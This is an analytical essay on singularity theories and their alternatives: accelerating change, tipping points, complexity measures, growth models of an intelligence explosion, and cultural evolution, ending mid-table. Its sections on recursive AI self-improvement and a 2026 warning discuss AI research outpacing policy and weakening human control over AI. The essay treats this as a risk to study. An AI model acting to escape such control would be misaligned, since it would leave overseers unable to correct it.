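# Tipping Points and Accelerating Complexity as Alternatives to the Technological Singularity

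## What the theories have in common and the curves they use

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time when technological change becomes so fast or so deep that forecasts made before it fail. In the best-known account, artificial intelligence causes it when a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still, until the process is beyond its makers' control. Other theories explain the acceleration of history without giving any single machine that role. They come from Big History (the study of the cosmos, life and humanity as one continuous history), cosmology, cultural evolution, systems theory, economics and sociology. In all of them, a society and its tools, institutions and energy supply form a whole system that crosses thresholds as it grows more complex, and AI is one recent part of that process.

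Theorists disagree about what comes next. Some expect the acceleration to level off, some expect change to decline, and others expect people and machines to join in a new kind of global organisation. Much of this disagreement is real, but some of it arises because theorists use the same words and curves for different things.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). In a sentence that does not mention thinking machines, Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the accelerating progress of technology and "changes in the mode of human life". These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

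The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) shifted the focus to machines in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, and instead made superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Such intelligence might come from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology, and he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He chose the word "singularity" because he thought that at this point "our models must be discarded". The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) returned the emphasis to speed in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He described the singularity as change so rapid and profound that it ruptures human history. Unlike Vinge, he believed that we can still make meaningful statements about life after it.

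Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted these uses into three schools:

- *Accelerating change.* Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the pace of the future. A stronger version adds that the curves are smooth enough to date inventions in advance.
- *Event horizon*, or a limit to prediction. Minds better than human ones will make the future strange. In the strong version nobody less intelligent can predict it at all.
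- *Intelligence explosion.* Smarter minds build smarter minds, as the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965. A more recent version, Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, traces the loop through software, chip technology and chip production.

Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions of the theories support one another, while the strong versions conflict. For example, anyone who extrapolates the present trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that smarter minds will neither speed up the trend nor make it unpredictable.

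The theories of growing complexity are mostly theories of accelerating change, and Ulam's sentence fits them better than it fits Vinge's idea. Whether they describe a "singularity" depends on the definition. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that every careful account combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The physicist Eric Chaisson's account does not meet that test. He accepts acceleration, and even superintelligence, but sees no reason to rank this step above earlier ones on a cosmic scale.

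### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil gave the most explicit account of accelerating change, which treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces methods that help create the next, so the process speeds up. As it becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources, and the rate of exponential growth itself increases. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, yields exponential growth only until it runs out of potential. A different method then takes over, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm shift.

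Kurzweil's evidence from computing covers 49 machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote, through five successive technologies from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He estimated that the rate of progress in technology as a whole doubles about every decade, and he based his forecast of some 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century on that estimate. If each decade runs at twice the pace of the one before, ten decades amount to 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years at the pace of 2001.

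The case is stronger for speed per dollar, which engineers can measure, than for technology as a whole. The broader claim depends on which events an author chooses to count as paradigm shifts.

### Where the alternatives fit

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Anders Sandberg, 2010) lists nine meanings of the term in use. Six are variants or extremes of the three schools. These are accelerating change, self-improving technology, intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, the prediction horizon and infinite progress, though few if any people defend infinite progress. Most of the alternatives to the singularity fall under the other three meanings, which are phase transition, inflection point and complexity disaster.

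A phase transition is a shift to a new form of organisation. Valentin Turchin and Francis Heylighen, who both come from cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), expect a metasystem transition. In a metasystem transition, independent systems join under a new level of control and act as one.

In inflection-point theories, growth is S-shaped, and the "singularity" is merely the moment when acceleration turns into deceleration. The forecaster Theodore Modis drew such a curve through the major turning points of cosmic and human history. David LePoire fitted one to the history of physics and found its midpoint at 1925, which would put the singularity of physics a century ago.

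In a complexity disaster, denser connections increase both benefits and instability until a crisis changes the dynamics. Geoffrey West and his colleagues worked out a version for cities, which Sandberg summarises. Wealth and innovation grow faster than a city's population, in proportion to the population raised to a power β above 1. Growth would become infinite at a finite date, but resources run out first, and the city collapses unless an innovation raises the limit. The time available to find each new innovation is inversely proportional to the city's population raised to the power β − 1, so it shortens as the city grows. If β were 1.2, a city ten times larger would have only 63 percent as long. The physicist Didier Sornette and Anders Johansen fitted curves that also end at a finite date to data on world population, economic output and finance. They took this as a sign that the present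 era will end even if innovations of the familiar kind continue.

The classes overlap. Sandberg puts the economist Robin Hanson under accelerating change, phase transition and inflection point. Hanson describes economic history as a few long periods of steady growth with abrupt jumps between them.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Behind these positions stand three curves. Let X be the quantity that grows, and X′ its increase per year.

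In exponential growth, X′ = gX. The percentage rate is constant, and so is the doubling time.

In hyperbolic growth, X′ = gX². The percentage growth rate rises with X, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The solution, C/(t* − t), goes to infinity at the date t*, which is a mathematical singularity.

In logistic growth, X′ = r(K − X)X, where K is the upper limit of X. While X is small, K − X stays close to K and growth is almost exponential. The curve reaches its inflection point at X = K/2, where growth stops accelerating, although X still rises.

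All three curves in the table start at 1 and initially grow at 2 percent a year. The hyperbolic curve reaches its singularity in year 50, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 5.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 2.02 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50.00 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 7.39 | no value | 3.76 |
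| 200 | 54.60 | no value | 4.87 |

After ten years, the values of the three curves lie within 3 percent of one another, and estimates of ancient population or output are far less accurate than that. Near the start, all three curves are approximately 1 + 0.02t. They differ only from the next term on, which is 0.0002t² for the exponential, 0.0004t² for the hyperbolic and 0.00015t² for the logistic. A long record can still separate hyperbolic from exponential growth, because doubling times shrink under hyperbolic growth. A distant ceiling is much harder to detect. Raising the logistic ceiling from 5 to 50 would change the value in year 20 only from 1.46 to 1.49, and the logistic curve in the table does not reach its inflection point until year 55.

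A formula can be useful even if it reaches infinity in finite time. Some economists have disagreed, and Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen ruled out any model of knowledge that does so, which excludes every φ above 1 in the equation X′ = gX^φ. Sandberg replied that a model of such a complicated process does not have to hold for all time. Physicists likewise treat the singularities in theories of gravity as signs of where those theories stop applying. World population is a good example of a process that such a formula described for a limited period. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it with a hyperbola that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve fitted past data well, but population began to diverge from it around 1970 and was still finite when that date passed.

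Small changes in an equation determine whether it has a singular date. One of Sandberg's examples is X′ = (1 + log X)X, whose solution, exp(eᵗ − 1), stays finite at every t. Squaring the logarithm changes the solution to exp(tan t), which becomes infinite at t ≈ 1.57. Kurzweil's law is close to the boundary between these two cases. He insists that growth rates stay finite, and they do in his equations because computing resources grow exponentially, independently of knowledge. Sandberg asked why more knowledge should not also increase those resources. With any such feedback, Kurzweil's model would also reach infinity at a finite date.

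### Tipping points, milestones and steep curves

Like "singularity", "tipping point" has many meanings. *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues, 2018) identifies 23 distinct features in published definitions. Here it means a threshold at which a small disturbance changes a system's state or development qualitatively and irreversibly. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a three-part test: self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence.

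They express the feedback as a loop gain g, where Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t). If g is 0.8, a disturbance of 1 causes a further change of 0.8, then 0.64, and so on, shrinking toward zero and adding up to 5. If g is 1.1, each round is larger than the last and the change keeps growing on its own. The threshold is the set of conditions under which g passes 1. It is rarely a single number. For example, the amount of deforestation that would tip the Amazon also depends on temperature, rainfall and fire. Persistence means that the system does not return by itself when the pressure eases. To clear a lake clouded by algae, people usually have to cut nutrients far below the level that clouded it. Abrams and colleagues prefer "persistence" to "irreversibility" because deliberate effort can sometimes undo a tipped state.

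The intelligence explosion is a claim about a tipping point in this sense. Yudkowsky called the enhancement of intelligence "a classic tipping point". He argued that a runaway requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, which is the condition g > 1. The rival camps therefore agree on the mechanism but disagree about whether the loop runs inside AI research or through society as a whole.

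A milestone is an event, such as the appearance of the first cities, that an author counts as a major step in the growth of complexity. This is a weaker standard than the one for a tipping point, because the event only has to be important. Some milestones may well have been tipping points, but showing this requires identifying the feedback loop, the threshold and the lock-in.

The steep part of an S-curve is not a tipping point either. Smartphones spread quickly, with network effects and lock-in, but Abrams and colleagues don't count them as a tipping point because there was no sharp threshold. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls from the start, and the growth mechanism doesn't change at the inflection point. *Inflection Points and Industry Change* (2016) makes a similar criticism of Andy Grove, the former head of Intel, who used "inflection point" for the make-or-break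 moments of a company. On a symmetric S-curve, the inflection point lies in the stable middle, while the dangerous moments would be expected near the start or near saturation. Forecasting an inflection point therefore requires evidence about rates over time, whereas forecasting a tipping point requires evidence about a mechanism.

### Complexity and its stand-ins

These authors loosely use "complexity" to mean how many different, interacting and organised parts a system has. There is no agreed way to measure it. *Measuring complexity* (Wiesner and Ladyman, 2019) explains that complexity is a collection of features, not all of which appear in every complex system, so a single number can capture at most one aspect of it. The textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) dismisses the search for a universal measure as no longer a valid scientific target. Pure randomness is a problem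 for one standard measure, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text, because random letters score as more complex than any book of the same length. There are dozens of other measures, and *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) lists questions that a useful one should settle, such as whether a desert is more or less complex than a tundra.

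Theorists of long-run history measure complexity indirectly. Modis uses the spacing of milestones, assuming that a milestone adds more complexity the sooner the next one follows. The sociologist Andrey Korotayev also uses milestones and fits a hyperbola to the rate at which they occur. Sandberg warns that such lists are short, that recent events look larger than remote ones, and that authors can unintentionally pick dates that suit their expectations. Modis and Kurzweil plotted the same set of turning points, but Modis found a logistic curve and Kurzweil found a rate that doubles every decade.

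Chaisson uses energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system per second and per gram. It has units and applies to stars as well as cities, but it doesn't measure how a system's parts fit together. Turchin and Heylighen count levels of organisation, which captures structure but gives no rate, so it can't be used to predict when the next level will appear. The best data are on the size of a society, in people or output, but size is the measure furthest from complexity, since a population can double without becoming more organised.

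| Position | What its authors measure | What they expect next |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Paradigm shifts, computing speed per dollar | Ever faster progress at finite rates, as people merge with their technology |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky, Forethought) | Machine capability | AI systems that improve their successors, at more than human speed |
| Inflection point (Korotayev, LePoire) | Milestone spacing, scientific results | An end to acceleration, while the total still grows |
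| Peak and decline (Modis) | Milestone spacing | Major steps that come further and further apart |
| Cosmic trend (Chaisson) | Energy rate density | A continued rise, with AI as one more step |
| Higher level of organisation (Turchin, Heylighen) | Levels of control | A global superorganism |
| Complexity disaster (Sornette, West) | Population, cities, output | A crisis that innovation can at best postpone |
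| Growth in steps (Hanson) | World output | A jump to a much faster growth rate, perhaps in this century |

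## The rival view: an intelligence explosion

The case for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, began as a short verbal argument. Economists and computer scientists later turned it into growth models that show what must be true for the argument to hold.

### Good's argument

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could set a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The better-known version dates from 1965 and comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). It has four steps:

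1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and machine intelligence would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, because they follow almost directly from the definition. The fourth needs more support. As the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Good left it implicit that the process repeats. Even repetition is not enough, because the improvements fade out if the loop gain is below 1, and Good did not show how strong the loop is.

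Recent proponents also start from a weaker premise than Good, who assumed a machine more capable than any person. Their models only need software that does AI research about as well as people do, because a developer can run a great many copies of it.

I. J. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In 1959 he had left open whether the outcome would be a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

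### How capability feeds its own growth

The standard model is a single equation:

A′ = kAʳ

A is the capability of AI systems, A′ is its increase per year, and k sets the pace. The exponent r measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress, since doubling A multiplies A′ by 2ʳ.

If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, as in the hyperbolic case, where r is 2.

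A small gain of dA takes dA/(kAʳ) years, and adding up these times gives that date. Starting from A = 1, A reaches infinity in 1/(k(r − 1)) years for any r above 1. With k = 1 per year, that is 2 years for r = 1.5 and 1 year for r = 2. For r = 1, the sum grows without limit, so the curve never becomes vertical.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
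| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 3.31 | 10.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.00 | no value |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400.00 | no value |
| 5 | 12.25 | 148.41 | no value | no value |

After half a year, the highest curve is still only 28 percent above the lowest.

Research tends to get harder as a field matures, which seems to count against an r above 1. The economist Charles Jones built this tendency into a model of technology in 1995:

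A′ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 because people find the easy ideas first. Suppose that λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent of A is 0.5, and growth is slower than exponential.

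Now let AI systems do all the research. The amount of labour is L = CA, where C is the available computing power and A is the efficiency with which the software uses it. Substituting this for L gives

A′ = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the exponent of A rises from 0.5 to 1.3. Ideas are as hard to find as before, but every improvement now also enlarges the workforce that looks for the next one. Growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β. If β were 0.9, the exponent would be 0.9 and there would be no explosion, even with research fully automated.

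Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, because a more efficient system provides more researchers, not more intelligent ones. He treats it as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Why the time for one round matters

Ord's paper, from August 2026, shows that the standard equation makes a mathematical singularity look easier to reach than it is. When the right-hand side is a power of A, all growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg's equation with a logarithm was one exception, and Ord's main example is a simpler one:

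A′ = A log A

The percentage growth rate here is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the time needed to reach a given level grows as log(log A), which also has no limit, so A remains finite at every date. The solution is a double exponential, A₀ raised to the power eᵗ. From a starting value of 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

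Under Ord's blow-up condition, if A′ = f(A) and f(A) stays positive, a singularity occurs only when the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity is finite. The integral is finite for A(log A)² but not for A log A, which gives faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and they learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. Ord concedes that such growth occupies a narrow zone, and that any tendency for ideas to get harder to find could easily push growth out of it.

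The zone is much wider in a model that includes the generation time, Ord's term for how long one round of improvement takes. In a differential equation, each gain feeds back at once, but in practice a developer or an AI system first has to design, train and test the successor.

If r = 2 and k = 1 again, but the gains arrive once a year, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five years. The continuous version would have reached infinity after one year. With a fixed generation time, only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount, so no exponent, however large, can produce a vertical asymptote.

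For a singularity, the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that takes six months, so computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. When the rounds shorten this quickly, the gain per round hardly matters and can even shrink, as long as the total grows without bound. But if the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, there is no singularity even with huge gains, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite.

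Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system may be able to rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's chips could take decades. The quick improvement loops cover only a small part of what makes a system better at research, so their gains would soon run out. He therefore expects a strong feedback loop, by default, to produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity.

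He does not find this reassuring. If AI made research ten times faster and left the shape of the curve unchanged, each year would still bring a decade of progress. Early measurements also would not reveal which kind of growth was under way, because the blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level, including levels nobody has reached.

### Where the curve ends

Proponents do not predict infinite capability, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect that frictions would bend a hyperbolic curve into an S-shape long before the date at which it would reach infinity. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that physical and computational limits must eventually end the acceleration.

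In Ord's sketch, growth is exponential while people do the research, then faster than exponential as automation shortens the generation time. Once the generation time can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally it levels off. The plateau could come from the limits of intelligence itself, but also from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data, or from a flaw in the system that started the process.

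This curve has an inflection point, just like those of Korotayev and LePoire. The two camps disagree about how far and how fast growth goes before it starts to slow. Genewein and colleagues argue that growth is unlikely to stop near the human level, at least for groups of AI systems, because developers can copy digital systems along with their memories, run them faster and pool what they learn. These advantages grow with computing power. The argument is plausible, but it shows only that the human level is not a natural ceiling, not where the ceiling is.

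Some measures can also go to infinity without anything infinite happening. Ord's example is the average time between a system's failures, which becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100 percent. Such a system has mastered one kind of task but may still lack abilities that people have.

### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A fast takeoff lasts months or less and a slow one lasts many years or decades, although there is no agreed boundary between them. The length depends on how many rounds of self-improvement are needed and how long each one takes. Suppose there are ten rounds and the first lasts three months. If every round takes three months, the takeoff lasts two and a half years. If each round is 10 percent shorter than the one before, it lasts about 20 months, and if each is half as long as the one before, it lasts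 about six months.

Software is the most likely source of a fast takeoff, because a developer can put a better program to work on research almost immediately. Better chips take longer because they require factories and data centres. A takeoff that depended on chip production would be slower, but it could continue after software had reached its limits.

A fast takeoff in AI would not necessarily mean equally fast change in society. Forethought's *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* predicts that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Chan and colleagues are more cautious, accepting that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time. These are the slower parts of the social system that the rival theories emphasise. In a slow takeoff, institutions could adapt between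 advances, and the result might be hard to distinguish from the long growth of complexity that those theories describe.

### Four routes to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* appeared in June 2026. By AGI (artificial general intelligence), Genewein and colleagues mean a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Their standard for ASI (artificial superintelligence) is far higher. It has to outperform large groups of experts in virtually every field. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They describe four ways to get from one to the other:

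- *Scaling.* Developers keep adding computing power and data. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, investment 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplied together, these come to about 11, which the report rounds down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by 10 billion.
- *New paradigms.* Researchers replace today's methods with better ones. This route is the hardest to forecast.
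- *Collectives.* Many human-level systems form organisations or markets that are more capable than any member. Turchin and Heylighen's metasystem transition is a similar idea, although they expect people to be part of the whole.
- *Recursive self-improvement.* AI systems produce better designs, better training data or a better division of labour for their successors.

The routes can operate at the same time and reinforce one another. Only the last is an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, so superintelligence could arrive without one.

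Genewein and colleagues also list seven possible bottlenecks but leave open how serious each one is. One is that research gets harder. They cite an estimate that maintaining the long-run pace of improvement in computer chips now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If the researchers were AI systems, however, about 15 months of growth in effective computing power would be enough to run 18 times as many at the same cost. This would supply the extra thinking, but the AI systems would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

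Another possible bottleneck is that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones. The report suggests that a model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably not arrive at general relativity. Evaluation is also a problem, because people would need reliable ways to score work better than their own. If AI progress continues to accelerate, Genewein and colleagues think the result may be a series of transformations across science and technology rather than a single step when AI reaches the human level. On this point they are closer than Good was to the theories of successive thresholds.

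### The September 2026 warning

On 28 September 2026, Chan and colleagues warned that automating AI research might soon set off an intelligence explosion. The 22 authors include the modern AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

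The paper focuses on software and begins by estimating the size of the potential AI workforce. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person a day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's.

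Whether such a workforce would keep accelerating depends on diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues use r for λ/β, which differs from the exponent in the growth equation, although both have a threshold of 1. They take their estimates of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the exponent in the growth equation would be 1.39. Each doubling of software quality would then take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast, and a year's worth at today's pace would take five weeks.

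These numbers are fragile. In two of the three areas, the 90 percent range for r extends below 1, where progress would fade. The average λ also exceeds 1, the maximum in Jones's model, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. A likely reason, which Chan and colleagues raise, is that computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from more chips. And if the doublings continued to shorten at the same rate, infinitely many would fit into about 19 months, ending only two months after progress becomes ten times faster. The formula must fail at some point, and it doesn't show whether that happens before or after the tenfold increase.

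The paper discusses three further frictions. The most serious is computing power. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion, but nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow this way. The other two frictions are that some tasks may be hard to automate and that some processes take time, such as training runs of three months or more. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

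They do not present an explosion as certain. They argue for acting now because it could outpace normal policymaking, weaken human control over AI and give one company or state overwhelming power. They want governments to require companies to report how much of their AI research is automated, to develop ways of slowing it down, and to prepare emergency plans.

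## Tipping points in culture and society

Self-reinforcing growth is much older than computers. People learn from one another, improve on what they learn and pass it on, so each generation can start with more than the last. Researchers in cultural evolution, who study how knowledge and customs spread and change, ask when this process sped up and why.

### Three tipping points in the history of information

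Bentley and O’Brien (2012), in *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, use "tipping point" in the same strict sense, irreversibility included, and add that the effects may appear long after the disturbance. The two anthropologists name three such points:

- *Language* let people store information in one another's minds. It leaves no fossils, but statistical studies of how languages diverge put its origin roughly 100,000 to 200,000 years ago.
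- *Storage outside the brain* became conspicuous in western Europe about 45,000 years ago, when cave art, ornaments and ritual multiplied. Writing, mass media and the internet later extended it.
- *Knowledge-handling technology* gathers, searches and combines information outside people, who then no longer limit how fast knowledge grows.

Bentley and O'Brien attribute farming, cities and every other great change to these advances in storing and communicating information. Other scholars have emphasized other causes. The anthropologist Leslie White, for instance, traced cultural evolution to the energy people harnessed, from their own muscles to nuclear power.

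### Why numbers matter

Culture accumulates through what researchers call the ratchet effect. A child learns a technique more or less unchanged, perhaps improves it a little, and later teaches the improved version. The improvement stays in use until somebody finds a better one.

Genes and culture also change each other. Dairy farming, for example, favoured people who could digest milk as adults. Learned habits can put strong pressure on genes because people copy those habits reliably for generations and because ideas spread faster than mutations. Farming also raised the number of people who could have ideas. There were perhaps six million people just before it began and almost seven billion when Bentley and O'Brien wrote, about 1,200 times as many.

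A culture loses complex skills when they die out faster than people improve them, and this happens more easily in small groups. Suppose each young person has a 5 percent chance of mastering a difficult craft. Among 20 learners, there is a 36 percent chance that nobody masters it and the craft is lost. Among 200 learners, the chance is about 1 in 28,500. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributed the loss of complex skills in prehistoric Tasmania to a shrinking pool of learners. Adam Powell and colleagues added chance and geography to Henrich's model. In their version, skills begin to build up over generations once enough people live near one another.

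Bentley and O'Brien think the cultural tipping point in Europe 45,000 years ago was caused by the arrival of more people in closer contact, not by a change in the human mind, as an older explanation held. Beads and engraved ochre from Africa, some tens of thousands of years older, fit their account because they appear only intermittently, as one would expect if small populations learned to make them and then lost the practice.

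More people do not always mean faster progress, however. In a later model, Vidiella, Carrignon and colleagues (2022), in *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change*, whose co-authors include Bentley and O'Brien, examined what happens when people choose among a great many options. Leaving out random errors of judgement, the probability that a person adopts option *i* is proportional to

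pᵢᴶ × e^(βUᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of people who already use the option and Uᵢ is how good it is. The exponent J measures how strongly popularity influences people's choices, and β measures how clearly people can see which option is better. At J = 1 people copy an option in proportion to its popularity, and above 1 they favour the majority more than proportionally.

Now suppose that one person in a population of N finds something better than what everyone else uses. It follows from the formula that at least one person, on average, will use it in the next round only if the improvement is larger than

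(J − 1) × ln(N − 1) / β

If J is 1, any improvement can start to spread. If J is 1.5, β is 0.25 and N is 1,000, the improvement has to exceed 13.8 units of quality. In a population of a million, it has to exceed 27.6. A larger population produces more inventions, but when people follow the crowd, each invention also has to be a bigger improvement to start spreading.

In simulations with β at 0.25, quality rose most when J, the strength of popularity bias, was about 1.1. At higher values of J, long standstills alternated with sudden jumps, and at very high values progress stopped. A culture can therefore change abruptly without an outside shock or exceptional genius. Bentley and O'Brien worried that people online face too much information to pick out what is useful. The model represents this as a lower β, which raises the barrier.

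### Tempo and mode

Bentley and O'Brien distinguish the tempo (rate) of change from its mode (kind). Early humans made the same general type of stone hand axe for about a million and a half years. Their tools changed during that time, but nothing in the record looks like a tipping point in how they stored information. A faster tempo may be a sign that the mode has changed, and it can also cause such a change. When technical knowledge goes out of date within a few years, parents and masters can no longer hand it down, so people have to learn it from their contemporaries.

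The pace of cultural change is hard to measure over long periods. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), which compares rates of change in archaeological and biological records, reports that measured cultural rates fall as the interval between measurements grows. A trait that changes back and forth over a thousand years may show little net change by the end. Older finds are usually further apart in time, so these longer intervals could account for part of the apparent acceleration of material culture.

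A change of mode is also hard to forecast from a curve, because the standard S-curve of adoption describes how an existing invention spreads and gives little information about when people will create the next one. Bentley and O'Brien found nothing in the archaeological record that would have let anyone predict the next stage. They point to warning signs that scientists have found in other systems, such as slower recovery from disturbances and larger fluctuations. Vidiella and colleagues found a warning sign in their simulations, where the variety of options in use rose sharply just before a jump. Nobody has yet shown that such signs would give useful notice of a real cultural transition.

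### Knowledge without people as the bottleneck

The tipping point in knowledge-handling technology closely resembles the intelligence explosion. In both, knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, and the process speeds up because people are no longer its slowest part. Bentley and O'Brien discuss computers that form and test hypotheses, and ask whether machines might replace people in science. The physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams saw no mechanism by which a machine could bring about a scientific revolution, while Ross King, who built a "robot scientist", and his colleagues expected machines to advance along a continuous scale of skill, as they had in chess, until they reached the level of Darwin or Newton.

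In Good's argument, the feedback comes from machines designing more intelligent machines. Bentley and O'Brien instead place it in the whole stock of human knowledge and the people, networks and tools that draw on it, so the process can accelerate without any machine becoming more intelligent. People may remain part of the process by merging with their technology. The anthropologists also see the present as one stage in a process more than a million years old, and they compare technology to a chemical reaction that speeds itself up until the ingredients run out. They therefore expect growth to level off eventually but give no date.

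Although the feedback in their account is clear, the account also has no counterpart to the exponent r in the growth models of AI research, so it gives no threshold at which the loop would run away. Storage outside the brain is a better candidate for a tipping point, because Powell's model includes a critical population density. Even there, calling the build-up of skills behind it "irreversible" is too strong, as the Tasmanian losses show.

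### A test on past societies

In *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) looked for historical evidence that societies cross thresholds in how they handle information. They used Seshat, a databank that records the features of past societies century by century. Their sample had 414 data points from 285 polities (politically independent societies, from villages to empires) in 30 regions. The records begin in the Neolithic and stop shortly before each region industrialised.

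Peter Turchin, a son of the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin, and his colleagues had already combined 51 Seshat variables into nine measures of complexity. Four describe scale: the polity's population, its territory, its capital's population and the number of levels in its hierarchies. The other five are government, infrastructure, writing, texts and money. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations of variables along which cases differ most, gave a single score that accounted for 77 percent of the variation. Turchin's team concluded that societies everywhere had developed in much the same way, with all nine measures rising together.

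Shin and colleagues suspected that this average hid a sequence, so they examined the second combination, which accounts for only 6 percent of the variation. It gives negative weights to the four measures of scale and positive weights to the other five, with the largest on writing, money and texts. The resulting score rises when information processing grows faster than scale and falls when scale grows faster. When they averaged it within successive bands of the overall score, it fell, rose and fell again.

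| Overall score | What grows faster | Societies near the upper boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Below −2.5 | Scale | Upper Egypt around 3600 BC, Iceland around AD 1000 |
| −2.5 to −0.5 | Information processing | Susiana in Iran around 3000 BC, Upper Egypt around 2100 BC |
| Above −0.5 | Scale | None |

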